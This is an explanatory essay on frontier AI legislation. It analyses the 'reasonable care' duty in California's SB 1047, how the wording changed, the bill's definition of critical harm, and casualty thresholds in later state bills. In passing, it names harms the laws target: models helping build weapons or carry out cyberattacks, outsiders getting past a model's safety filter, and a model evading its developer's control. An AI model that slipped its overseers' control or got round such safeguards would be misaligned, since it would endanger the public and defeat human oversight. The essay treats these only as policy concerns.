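# Reasonable care in frontier AI bills and the objection that it is too vague

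## What is a duty of reasonable care, and why would an AI bill use one?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to act carefully so as not to harm other people, and whoever breaks it may have to pay for the damage. The usual standard is reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Drivers, surgeons, landlords and shopkeepers all owe some version of this duty. In 2024 the California Legislature passed a bill that would have explicitly required companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence systems to take reasonable care that their products did not contribute to a catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it. Lawmakers in California, other states and Congress have since tried other wording, and people still argue about whether "reasonable care" is too vague a requirement for such companies.

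### Negligence and the reasonable person

The duty of reasonable care is part of negligence law, which lets people sue those who have hurt them through carelessness. LibreTexts' *Negligence*, an open textbook chapter, lists the four parts of a negligence claim as duty, breach, causation and damages. VCU Libraries' *Negligence Torts* gives the example of a house painter whose bucket of paint falls on the homeowner's car. The painter owed the homeowner a duty to work carefully, and he breached it if a reasonable painter would have done the job differently. The breach must have caused the damage to the car. The homeowner must also have suffered some harm, so she could not sue if the bucket had landed on the painter's own car, even though he would have been just as careless.

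The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, requires only that the carelessness be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The carelessness does not have to be the only cause, which matters for any product that a stranger might misuse.

Whether someone has breached a duty of reasonable care depends on what a reasonable person would have done. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), people are negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that such a person would do. The jury decides how that person would have acted. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) warns computer scientists not to confuse the reasonable person with the average person, who may sometimes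 text while driving even though a reasonable person would not. Doing one's honest best is also not enough. Rane cites *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly told him it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it, and it burned. The court held him to the caution of an ordinarily prudent man, regardless of his own view of the risk.

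The test stays the same, but it requires more care when the danger is greater. In *Flowers v. Torrance Memorial Hospital Medical Center* (1994), the California Supreme Court described the constant standard as care "commensurate with the risk posed by the conduct". Somebody moving explosives has to take more care than somebody moving furniture, and legislators don't need to specify how much more. Likewise, a company whose product might help to kill thousands of people owes a great deal of care.

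Courts have mostly declined to be more specific than that. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) include a 2018 appeal decision, *Coyle v. Historic Mission Inn Corp.*, in which the judges explained that each case presents different conditions, and ordinary care in one might be negligence in another. But a court ruling, a statute or a regulation can settle what a reasonable person does in a particular situation, so that a jury no longer has to work it out from scratch.

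### Rules, standards and vehicles in the park

Lawyers divide legal commands into rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule. The legislature has fixed its content in advance, and a driver doing 60 breaks it whatever the conditions. "Drive at a safe speed" is a standard. The speed it requires depends on the road, the weather and the traffic, and if there is a dispute, a court decides afterwards whether the driver's speed was safe in those conditions. Reasonable care is a standard, and one of the most general in law.

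Rules have doubtful cases too. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and, around it, a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where somebody has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies. His critic Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was settled. In Fuller's counterexample, which Schauer (2008) retells, a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that whoever wrote the rule had a memorial in mind.

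Hart called this open texture. A word is open-textured when its meaning alone does not settle whether it covers a new case. Hart's *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), traces the problem partly to language and partly to the people who make rules. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Legislators who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet have probably never asked themselves how much quiet they would give up for a child with an electric toy car. They could settle the question in advance by defining "vehicle" rigidly and applying that definition in every case. Hart objected that this settles "in the dark" questions that people can sensibly answer only once they arise.

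Hart described two ways for a legislature to regulate conduct that varies too much for a fixed rule. It can set a broad aim, such as safe systems of work, and have an expert agency write detailed regulations, with no penalties until the agency has done so. Or it can let individuals strike a reasonable balance, subject to correction by a court. His main example of the second method was due care in negligence. Stopping, looking and listening at a crossing is normally a sensible precaution that takes little effort, but it may be the wrong choice for a driver carrying a man who is bleeding to death. Nobody can list in advance every such trade-off between safety and other interests. Hart acknowledged that, when courts apply the standard this way, people may learn what it required of them only from a later judgment.

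### Frontier models and SB 1047

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a very large neural network that can write, program, answer scientific questions and, with access to other software, carry out tasks on its own. The developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Training uses enormous quantities of text and other data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Because nobody programs these abilities by hand, a developer learns much of what a model can do by testing it after training. Other people may then change the model further by training it on more data, connecting it to new tools or removing its safeguards.

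SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was California's attempt to regulate frontier AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate followed on 29 August by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which initially meant models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. The smallest machine cluster that met the bill's definition of a computing cluster, running at 10^20 operations a second, would take about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform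 that many operations. A company that adapted an existing covered model could also be covered if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. The state Attorney General would have enforced the act through civil lawsuits.

The duty applied before training began. A developer had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing its models and managing their risks. The plan had to be one that, if it worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", the bill's term for catastrophes such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" rather than reasonable care. Before releasing the model, the developer also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards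 in place.

Many of the bill's requirements were specific rules. A developer had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. But the bill did not list the tests to run or the safeguards to install, and a fixed list could have missed new dangers. Suppose that in 2024 it had required only a set of tests for whether a chatbot would explain how to culture a dangerous virus. A later model that refused every such question but could break into a power company's network unaided would have passed them all. The bill's opening findings said that "future development" in AI might make "novel threats" possible, and nobody can list precautions against threats that nobody has seen yet. A general duty of reasonable care can cover such threats without amendment, because what a reasonable developer would do changes as developers learn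 more.

Hart's account only partly supports this reasoning. He thought the court-based method suited fields where circumstances vary but have features familiar from common experience. Jurors know about roads and haystacks, but not about what a careful company does in the month before it releases a model that might help somebody make a pathogen. The agency method looks like a closer fit for such a field, but SB 1047 used it sparingly. A state agency was to update the computing thresholds and write regulations for the auditors, but on care itself developers had only to "consider" official guidance and the industry's best practices. Defenders of the duty can fairly reply that courts also judge surgeons and engineers, with help from expert witnesses. But those experts can describe long-established professional habits, while frontier developers in 2024 had only a few years' worth.

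It may also seem odd to write down a duty that already exists. Californians owe one another reasonable care under section 1714 of the state's Civil Code, and since *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) the courts have made exceptions only where public policy clearly supports one. Nothing in that principle exempts an AI company. But ordinary negligence law fits an AI catastrophe awkwardly:

- A claim for damages has to wait until somebody has suffered harm, which is late in the day if the harm is an epidemic.
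- Californian courts do not generally make people liable for failing to protect others from a third party, unless there is a special relationship, and the person who misuses a model would usually be a third party. A victim's lawyers could answer that the rule drops away when the defendant put the victim in peril in the first place. Whether releasing a model does that is an open question.
- In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) the state's Supreme Court found that a gas company had no duty in tort to guard against purely economic losses. Much of the cost of a cyberattack that closed a port without breaking anything might be of that kind.

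A statute can deal with such gaps. SB 1047 would have let a public official sue for court orders as well as money, and would have allowed civil penalties for violations that posed an imminent threat to public safety even if no one had yet been harmed. It would also have left ordinary negligence law in place.

Critics object that "reasonable care" is too vague a standard for frontier AI. The technology has so little settled practice, they argue, that a developer cannot know in advance what the standard requires and will find out only when a court rules against it. They say this uncertainty will lead companies to hold back useful models, or to spend money on lawyers that they might have spent on safety.

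The obvious alternative to a duty of reasonable care is a fixed checklist, but following one can become box-ticking. A developer can complete every step without reducing the risk, because the people who wrote the list were guessing about models that did not yet exist.

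## How did SB 1047 move from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"?

Reasonable care became SB 1047's main test in August 2024, six months after Senator Wiener introduced the bill. The first version required a developer to say whether it could rule out that its model was dangerous. By June, the developer needed justified confidence that the model's risks were acceptable. The final text required it to act as a careful developer would. These tests can lead to different results when the evidence about a model is ambiguous, as it often is.

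### Ruling out a dangerous model

As introduced on 7 February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide, before it began training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could make one only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was an ability that would make one of the bill's listed catastrophes significantly easier to cause than it would be without a covered model. An ability counted even if it surfaced only after outside experts had retrained the model. The developer also had to leave a reasonable margin for safety.

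The determination exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties. A developer that could not make one could still train its model, but it had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and follow all applicable guidance and a written safety and security protocol. From the start, the bill required that following this protocol give "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms.

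A developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so the bill let it make the determination in advance if the new model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks (standard tests of ability) than one of two kinds of model. The comparison model could be one that some developer had already cleared, or one outside the bill's scope that plainly had no hazardous capabilities. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that the bill would have created. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the 20 March version, describes how a developer that made an honest mistake would not be in breach if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

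On 16 April the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". It also made seeking the exemption optional by changing "shall" to "may", but kept "reasonably exclude" as the test.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still thought that no developer could comply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, includes its objection. The Chamber wrote that a developer has to train a model to test it, but under the bill could not start training until it had decided whether the model was exempt. It called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models.

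That overstated the problem. A developer that did not claim the exemption before training could train its model under the bill's safeguards, then test it and claim the exemption. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a company could claim the exemption before training by arguing that its model would be weaker than an exempt one. But a company building the most capable model in the world had no stronger model to compare it with, so the exemption before training was close to useless for that company. The Chamber was right that the leading developers could not honestly claim the exemption at that stage.

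The committee also found it confusing to ask for a judgement about a model that did not yet exist. It saw little sense in exempting some models when the bill assumed that any model above the computing threshold was risky. Its amendments ended the catch-22 by abolishing the exemption and requiring every developer of a covered model to write a protocol and assess the model's risks. Companies training covered models well behind the frontier lost an easy way to avoid these requirements, which was probably not what the Chamber wanted.

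### Reasonable assurance

By 5 June, the test for the exemption had changed from reasonably excluding a hazardous capability to providing reasonable assurance that the model did not have one. The 20 June version removed the exemption but kept "reasonable assurance" in the rules for the protocol, which had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The protocol also had to name the specific tests and test results that would be enough to provide that assurance.

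The test uses reasonableness twice. "Unreasonable risk" is about how much danger is acceptable, which can be more than zero. "Reasonable assurance" is about how sure the developer must be that the danger is below that level. The June amendments also shifted the focus of the test from what a model could do to the risk it posed. A model that would explain how to make a nerve agent if somebody removed its safeguards would have failed the February test, but it might have passed the June test if the developer kept the weights secure and the safeguards worked.

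The June text's one-sentence definition says only that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The same sentence was already in the version of 5 June. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes it correctly, in reply to critics who had claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe. But the definition does not settle whether a developer that is 60 per cent sure has done enough, or one that is 90 per cent sure, since both fall short of practical certainty.

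Auditors and nuclear regulators have used the phrase "reasonable assurance" for decades. An auditor who approves a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement, which auditing standards describe as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can license a reactor to operate only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety, and it has declined to define that standard as a percentage.

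In both fields the test is demanding, but people know roughly how to meet it. Auditors follow detailed standards on what evidence to collect. A reactor's owner provides much of the assurance by showing that the plant complies with a large body of technical regulations. Frontier developers in 2024 had very few comparable standards or rules. The Frontier Model Division was supposed to supply some of the missing detail through guidance, but it did not exist yet.

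### The August amendments

On 23 July Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that makes Claude, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and offered to support the bill if the Legislature amended it. The company wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes, rather than rely on pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders before anything had gone wrong (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Anthropic's reasoning, quoted in a forum comment headed *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, was that it was too early for the state to decide what measures companies should take, because the catastrophes were "still hypothetical" and developers were still working out best practices.

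Wiener announced amendments in mid-August and said they took Anthropic's concerns into account. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty of reasonable care. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the amended versions to 19 and 22 August.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the new wording in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm, so it emphasized testing models and reducing their risks. He added that reasonable care was the most common standard in existing liability law. The amendments also listed four factors for a court to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

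The testing rules changed along with the standard. Under the June text, a developer had to name its tests, and the results that would be sufficient, before training began. Calvin says this requirement was dropped because developers often work out their tests as they go. Under the final text, the protocol had to set out a testing procedure, and the developer had to record the specific tests and results before releasing the model.

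Two other targets of criticism went at the same time:

- **Perjury.** Developers would now send "statements of compliance" to the Attorney General, and the ordinary law on false documents would apply to them. Brookings doubts that this made much difference, since perjury requires a person to state something that he knows to be untrue, and prosecutors rarely bring such cases.
- **The Frontier Model Division.** Its main jobs, including guidance on safety, went to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government. A Board of Frontier Models, enlarged from five members to nine, would oversee that work.

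Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, to Governor Newsom. It thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain, and it judged the amended text to be about halfway between its own proposal and the original bill. The amendments gave Anthropic much of what it wanted on penalties. But a developer would still have to write a protocol before training, submit to audits and obey a ban on releasing some models, even if no one had been hurt.

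### One set of test results under three wordings

Suppose a developer has trained a covered model and wants to know whether it would help somebody grow a dangerous virus. The developer switches off the model's safeguards and gives the model to 20 biology students, while 20 others get only a search engine. Each student writes a plan for growing the virus. Experts judge six of the first group's plans workable and four of the second group's. The gap could easily be due to chance, but the trial is so small that it could also have missed a serious effect.

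Under the February wording, the developer cannot reasonably exclude the possibility that the model has a hazardous capability or comes close to having one, so it gets no exemption. It must keep up its security measures, follow the official guidance and certify its compliance every year. It can still release the model if it adds reasonable safeguards and no unreasonable risk remains.

Under the June wording there is no exemption to lose, but the developer must already have written down which results would provide reasonable assurance. If it had written "no statistically significant difference between the groups", the trial would meet the protocol. That would be a bad protocol, because a trial with 20 people in each group will seldom find a significant difference even when the model helps a lot. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, at the usual level of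 significance, the developer would need about 300 people in each group. It could instead try to show that its safeguards are strong enough for the model's underlying ability to matter less. Because doubt counts against the developer, it is hard to see how it has reasonable assurance until it has one kind of evidence or the other.

Under the August wording, the question is what a careful developer would do on seeing six workable plans against four. It would probably follow up, perhaps by running a larger trial, installing a filter that blocks questions about growing viruses, and paying outsiders to try to get past the filter. A developer that did all this competently might have taken reasonable care even if it still could not tell whether the model helped. One that released the model after only the first trial probably would not have.

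Between June and August, the test changed from what the developer could show about its model to how the developer had behaved. The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests. Reasonable care requires more as the danger grows, so a court might well decide that a careful developer would have paid for the larger trial.

### Penalties and court orders

The final text of SB 1047 allowed the main civil penalties only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. It capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices, and the penalty for later violations at 30 per cent. Earlier versions applied the same percentages to the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labour.

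If the computing power cost $100 million, the penalty limit was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. If it cost $500 million, the limits were $50 million and $150 million. The limit depended on the cost of the model and did not rise with the damage. A company whose $100 million model contributed to $5 billion of destruction would have faced the same $10 million limit for a first violation as one whose model caused far less damage. But the Attorney General could also sue for damages, including punitive damages, so a company could lose more than the penalty.

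Brookings calls the new condition the most significant amendment to the bill and reports that the Attorney General could now sue companies only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. That is roughly right about the main penalties, although the harm did not have to be critical, since any bodily injury or property damage was enough. It is wrong about lawsuits in general, because section 22606(a)(4) let the Attorney General sue for "injunctive or declaratory relief" without showing any harm. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires, which could have been a way to find out what reasonable care meant before anybody was hurt. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide favourable to the bill, also attaches the harm condition to fines but not to injunctions.

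Brookings may be less wrong in practice because, as Calvin writes, California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he describes as "high but reachable". An Attorney General who asked a court to stop the release of a model would therefore have had to show that something serious might happen, but would not have had to wait until it was about to happen.

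According to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June text allowed injunctions and shutdown orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but put no such condition on civil penalties. In August the penalties gained the condition and the injunctions lost it. Anthropic had asked for less pre-harm enforcement, and it got that for civil penalties. But the bill's sponsors kept a way for the state to act before harm occurred, and on paper they made it easier to use.

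### The ban on release

Section 22603 contains the developer's main duties. Subsections (a) and (b), on what to do before training and before release, refer repeatedly to reasonable care. Subsection (c) doesn't use that term and instead prohibits a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model will cause or materially enable a critical harm.

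Read literally, subsection (c) is a separate, stricter duty. Suppose the developer in the example runs the larger trial, tests its filter thoroughly and releases the model. A month later, an outside researcher finds a simple trick that gets past the filter every time, and the model can then greatly help anyone growing the virus. The developer took reasonable care, so it complied with subsections (a) and (b). But the unreasonable risk existed at release, and subsection (c) has no exception for a developer that did not know about it.

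The bill's history supports that reading. Before June, a developer had only to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly committee worried that this might merely require developers to try their best, so it rewrote the provision as a prohibition. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", but the prohibition, in subsection (c), had never contained the first phrase, and the amendments did not add the second. The *Section-By-Section Summary* lists the prohibition as a separate requirement.

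Still, a court could have read the two duties as nearly the same. In negligence law, an unreasonable risk is usually one that a reasonable person would not have taken, given what they knew or should have known. The *Summary* defines it similarly, as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. If a court judged the risk on the information available on the day of release, a developer that had looked carefully and found nothing would have complied with subsection (c) as well.

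The wording favours the stricter reading, though I don't consider the point settled, and no court will now rule on it. The choice of reading would have mattered most for injunctions. On the stricter reading, the Attorney General could have asked a court to halt a release without proving that anyone had been harmed or that the developer had been careless. Accounts that describe the bill as simply restating negligence law tend to leave this out.

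### Weaker or clearer?

Critics on the safety side saw the August amendments as a defeat. In an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, a group that campaigned on AI transparency wrote that pressure from business had led Wiener to "effectively erase" the bill's enforcement mechanisms, and that "requirements became suggestions". The bill's supporters emphasised clarity. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes reasonable care as a well-established standard, and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who still opposed the bill, credited the amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity". According to Brookings, the change of wording would probably have produced less rigour on safety and more legal certainty.

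The complaint about suggestions goes too far. Developers would still have had to write, publish and follow a protocol, report incidents and keep unreasonably risky models off the market. Audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028, although developers would no longer have needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The changes mainly weakened the penalties. Under the June text, the state could have fined a company for having a poor protocol. Under the final text, it would have had to wait until somebody was hurt or the public was in imminent danger, when a fine would be a poor substitute for the missing precautions.

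The change from assurance to care probably weakened the bill too, but by less. It matters when a developer has done sensible work and remains unsure, because the August wording is more forgiving in that case. Whether that is a fault depends on how often more testing can remove uncertainty about a frontier model. If a few more months of work would usually resolve it, a standard that makes the developer keep going is better. If some doubt will remain whatever the developer does, reasonable assurance comes close to a ban on the most capable models, despite what the definition said about practical certainty.

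The change made the standard somewhat clearer. Lawyers know how to argue about reasonable care, which evidence is relevant and who decides. They could say much less about reasonable assurance, which the bill defined only by what it did not mean. But developers also want to know how many people to include in a trial and how long to test a filter, and negligence cases do not help with those questions much more than the June text did.

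Anthropic noticed a version of this problem in August. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) lists auditing among the company's remaining concerns. The bill required auditors to check compliance with every requirement in section 22603, including the duties of reasonable care. An auditor could easily check whether a company had followed its own protocol, because the protocol had to set out its requirements objectively. But to judge whether the protocol was careful enough, an auditor in 2026 would have had to decide what reasonable care required of a frontier developer, probably before any court had done so. Anthropic did not expect this to lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm had occurred, but it was not sure.

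## What counted as a "critical harm", and how clear was the line?

SB 1047's duty of reasonable care covered only the risk of a "critical harm", so its scope depended on how that term was defined. Section 22602(g) of the California Legislature's final text defined it in more detail than the duty, using one fixed number and several terms that a court would have had to interpret.

### The four kinds of harm

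The bill listed four kinds of critical harm. In each, a covered model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm:

- Somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the result is mass casualties.
- A model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, and the result is mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
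- A model acting with limited human oversight does something that would be a crime if a human did it, and the result is mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of comparable severity to the first three.

The only number in the definition was $500 million, which would have risen with inflation every year from 2026. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", although that was the only test for weapons. Casualties normally include the injured as well as the dead, but there is no agreed figure for how many make a mass. A federal law on violent crime defines "mass killings" as three or more killings in a single incident. Emergency planners use "mass casualty incident" for one that overwhelms local services, which might take a dozen victims in a small town and hundreds in Los Angeles. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed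 five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, and a court could reasonably have decided either way on whether that qualified. The uncertainty would seldom have mattered to a developer, though, because a company that fears its model could help somebody start an epidemic is not trying to work out whether 20 or 200 people would fall ill.

Several other terms were open to interpretation. "Materially enabled" was the most important because it applied to all four kinds of harm. The June text covered any harm that a model "caused or enabled", which might have included an attack whose planner used a chatbot to book a hotel. Adding "materially" ruled out such trivial help, but left unclear whether the bill covered a model that saved skilled hackers two months' work on an attack they would have managed anyway.

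The definition of "critical infrastructure" covered systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The power grid clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a payroll company that half the state's employers rely on would.

"Limited human oversight" replaced the June text's "autonomously". The phrase matters most for AI agents, models that use other software to carry out a series of actions. Most people would call oversight limited if a user approves an agent's plan in the morning and reads its log at night. The answer is less clear if the user approves every tenth action, or approves every action without reading it.

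The definition of which crimes counted became less precise over the summer. The June text counted only conduct that would be a "serious or violent felony", and California law has fixed lists of those felonies, which include murder and robbery but not ordinary fraud or hacking. The final text covered any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It also dropped the June text's reference to a human with the "requisite mental state", but a court would probably have imagined a human with criminal intent anyway, because otherwise it would have had to decide whether a model can intend anything.

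### Information an ordinary person could find

The definition had three exclusions. The main one was for harm from information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. For example, bleach bottles carry a warning not to mix bleach with ammonia, so if a model repeated that warning, any harm someone did with the information would not have counted as a critical harm.

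Until June 2024 the bill's hazardous-capability test counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that this might exempt an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. Senator Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee they had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore limited the exclusion to information "otherwise publicly accessible".

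The committee admitted that its wording was imperfect. The wording would in effect give AI developers some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not address the possibility that the information online had come from another advanced AI model. The final text dealt with the second problem by requiring that the information come from a source other than a covered model, and it added the words "reasonably" and "ordinary person".

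The committee was right about the robot, but the old comparison worked fairly well for information, because what matters about a dangerous set of instructions is how much harder the attack would be without them. Under the final wording, the test was instead whether a person could get the information, which left unclear whether a document counts as accessible to someone who can download it but not understand it.

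The other two exclusions mostly repeated the requirement that the model caused or materially enabled the harm. The first covered harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do harm. The second covered harm that did not result from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model. The second exclusion might have mattered if another company had retrained a model so heavily that the danger came from the retraining.

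### Four cases

Suppose a criminal gang uses a covered model to write phishing emails that appear to come from banks, and takes $600 million from consumers. Humans choose the victims, send the emails and move the money, so the part of the definition on crimes by models does not apply. Nor does the part on infrastructure, because a customer's bank account is not critical infrastructure even if the banking system is. That leaves the catch-all for other grave harms. The sum is large enough, but a court would probably have hesitated to call consumer fraud a grave harm to public safety and security. If the catch-all covered frauds run by humans, there would have been little point in limiting the part on crimes by models to those with limited human oversight.

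The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, however, in which a coalition of business groups urged legislators to vote against the bill in August 2024, objected that the definition was so broad that it included "automated phishing campaigns". Some campaigns would have been included. If an agent found the victims, wrote the emails and collected $600 million with little supervision, the fraud would be a crime that requires intent, and the loss would be over the threshold. But the alert mentioned neither the supervision condition nor the threshold, and a campaign that took $5 million would not have been a critical harm however automated it was. Although the alert listed the example under a heading about vagueness and overbreadth, it is at most an example of overbreadth, because the coalition could tell that such a campaign was covered and thought it should not be.

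A harder case is an agent that, with little human supervision, breaks into 40 companies' networks and causes $520 million in losses. Unauthorised access to computers is a crime in California, so the case depends on the amount, and the bill did not define "damage". If $60 million of the total is a fall in one victim's share price, and a court leaves that out, the remaining $460 million would fall below the threshold. A court would also have had to decide whether to add the 40 break-ins together. The date could matter too, because the threshold would have risen with inflation. If inflation ran at 3 per cent, the threshold would have been $515 million in 2026 and about $530 million in 2027, so the same losses might have counted in December 2026 but not in January 2027.

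Suppose a model takes the steps for growing a dangerous virus from 30 scientific papers, puts them in order and fills in what the scientists left out. Someone uses the result to start an epidemic that kills thousands. The developer would argue that every paper was public. The Attorney General would reply that the relevant information was the finished recipe, which no ordinary person could have put together. The Attorney General has the better argument, at least about the missing steps, which were not public anywhere. If the model had only put published steps in order, the developer would have a reasonable defence, and the outcome would depend on how a court interpreted "accessible".

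The last case is a cyberattack on a power grid, conducted by a model, that does $450 million of damage. It might count as a critical harm even though that figure is below $500 million. People may have died when the power failed, and a court might have decided there were enough deaths to count as mass casualties. The total could also easily pass $500 million if damage includes spoiled food and closed factories as well as broken equipment.

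The catch-all adds another doubt, because $450 million of damage is comparable in severity to $500 million. Counting such damage would have turned the bill's only fixed number into a rough guide, so a court would more likely have read the catch-all as covering other kinds of harm, not listed kinds that fell just short of the definition.

The catch-all covered harms that the other categories missed. Suppose a model helps terrorists design ordinary explosives that kill 400 people in a stadium. The attack involves no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and no cyberattack, and humans are in charge throughout, so only the catch-all applies. It would be strange for a law about AI catastrophes to leave this case out. But the catch-all also left developers without a complete list of what to test for, and such an open-ended clause would be an obvious target for a constitutional vagueness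 challenge.

Disputes about damage totals would have mattered less to developers than these cases suggest. No pre-release test can show that a model could do $450 million of damage to a grid but not $500 million, and a developer that broke the bill's rules could still have faced civil penalties over an attack that fell short of the threshold.

### Thresholds in later bills

Later bills put a number on casualties as well as damage. SB 53, which became law in California in September 2025, uses the term "catastrophic risk". A database of AI laws has the text as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

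- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

There is no catch-all.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces the definition to the working group that Governor Newsom set up after his veto. The group recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning the danger that models add beyond what earlier technology, such as search engines, already allowed. This is close to the "significantly more difficult" test that the same committee had removed from SB 1047. In the committee's example, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could guide them through making a new one. An earlier version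 of SB 53 set the casualty figure at more than 100 people.

New York's legislature originally chose different figures. The bill it passed in 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), kept the term "critical harm" and required 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition almost word for word. Illinois adopted a virtually identical definition in SB 315, according to the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

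A rival Illinois bill, SB 3444 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*), used New York's original figures in its definition. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Anthropic returned to California's figures in a draft federal bill it circulated in 2026. Under the draft, the threat would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its creator's control, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

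| Bill | Status | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | What the threshold decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Which harms developers must take care to avoid |
| California SB 53 | Law, 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Which risks large developers must plan for and report on |
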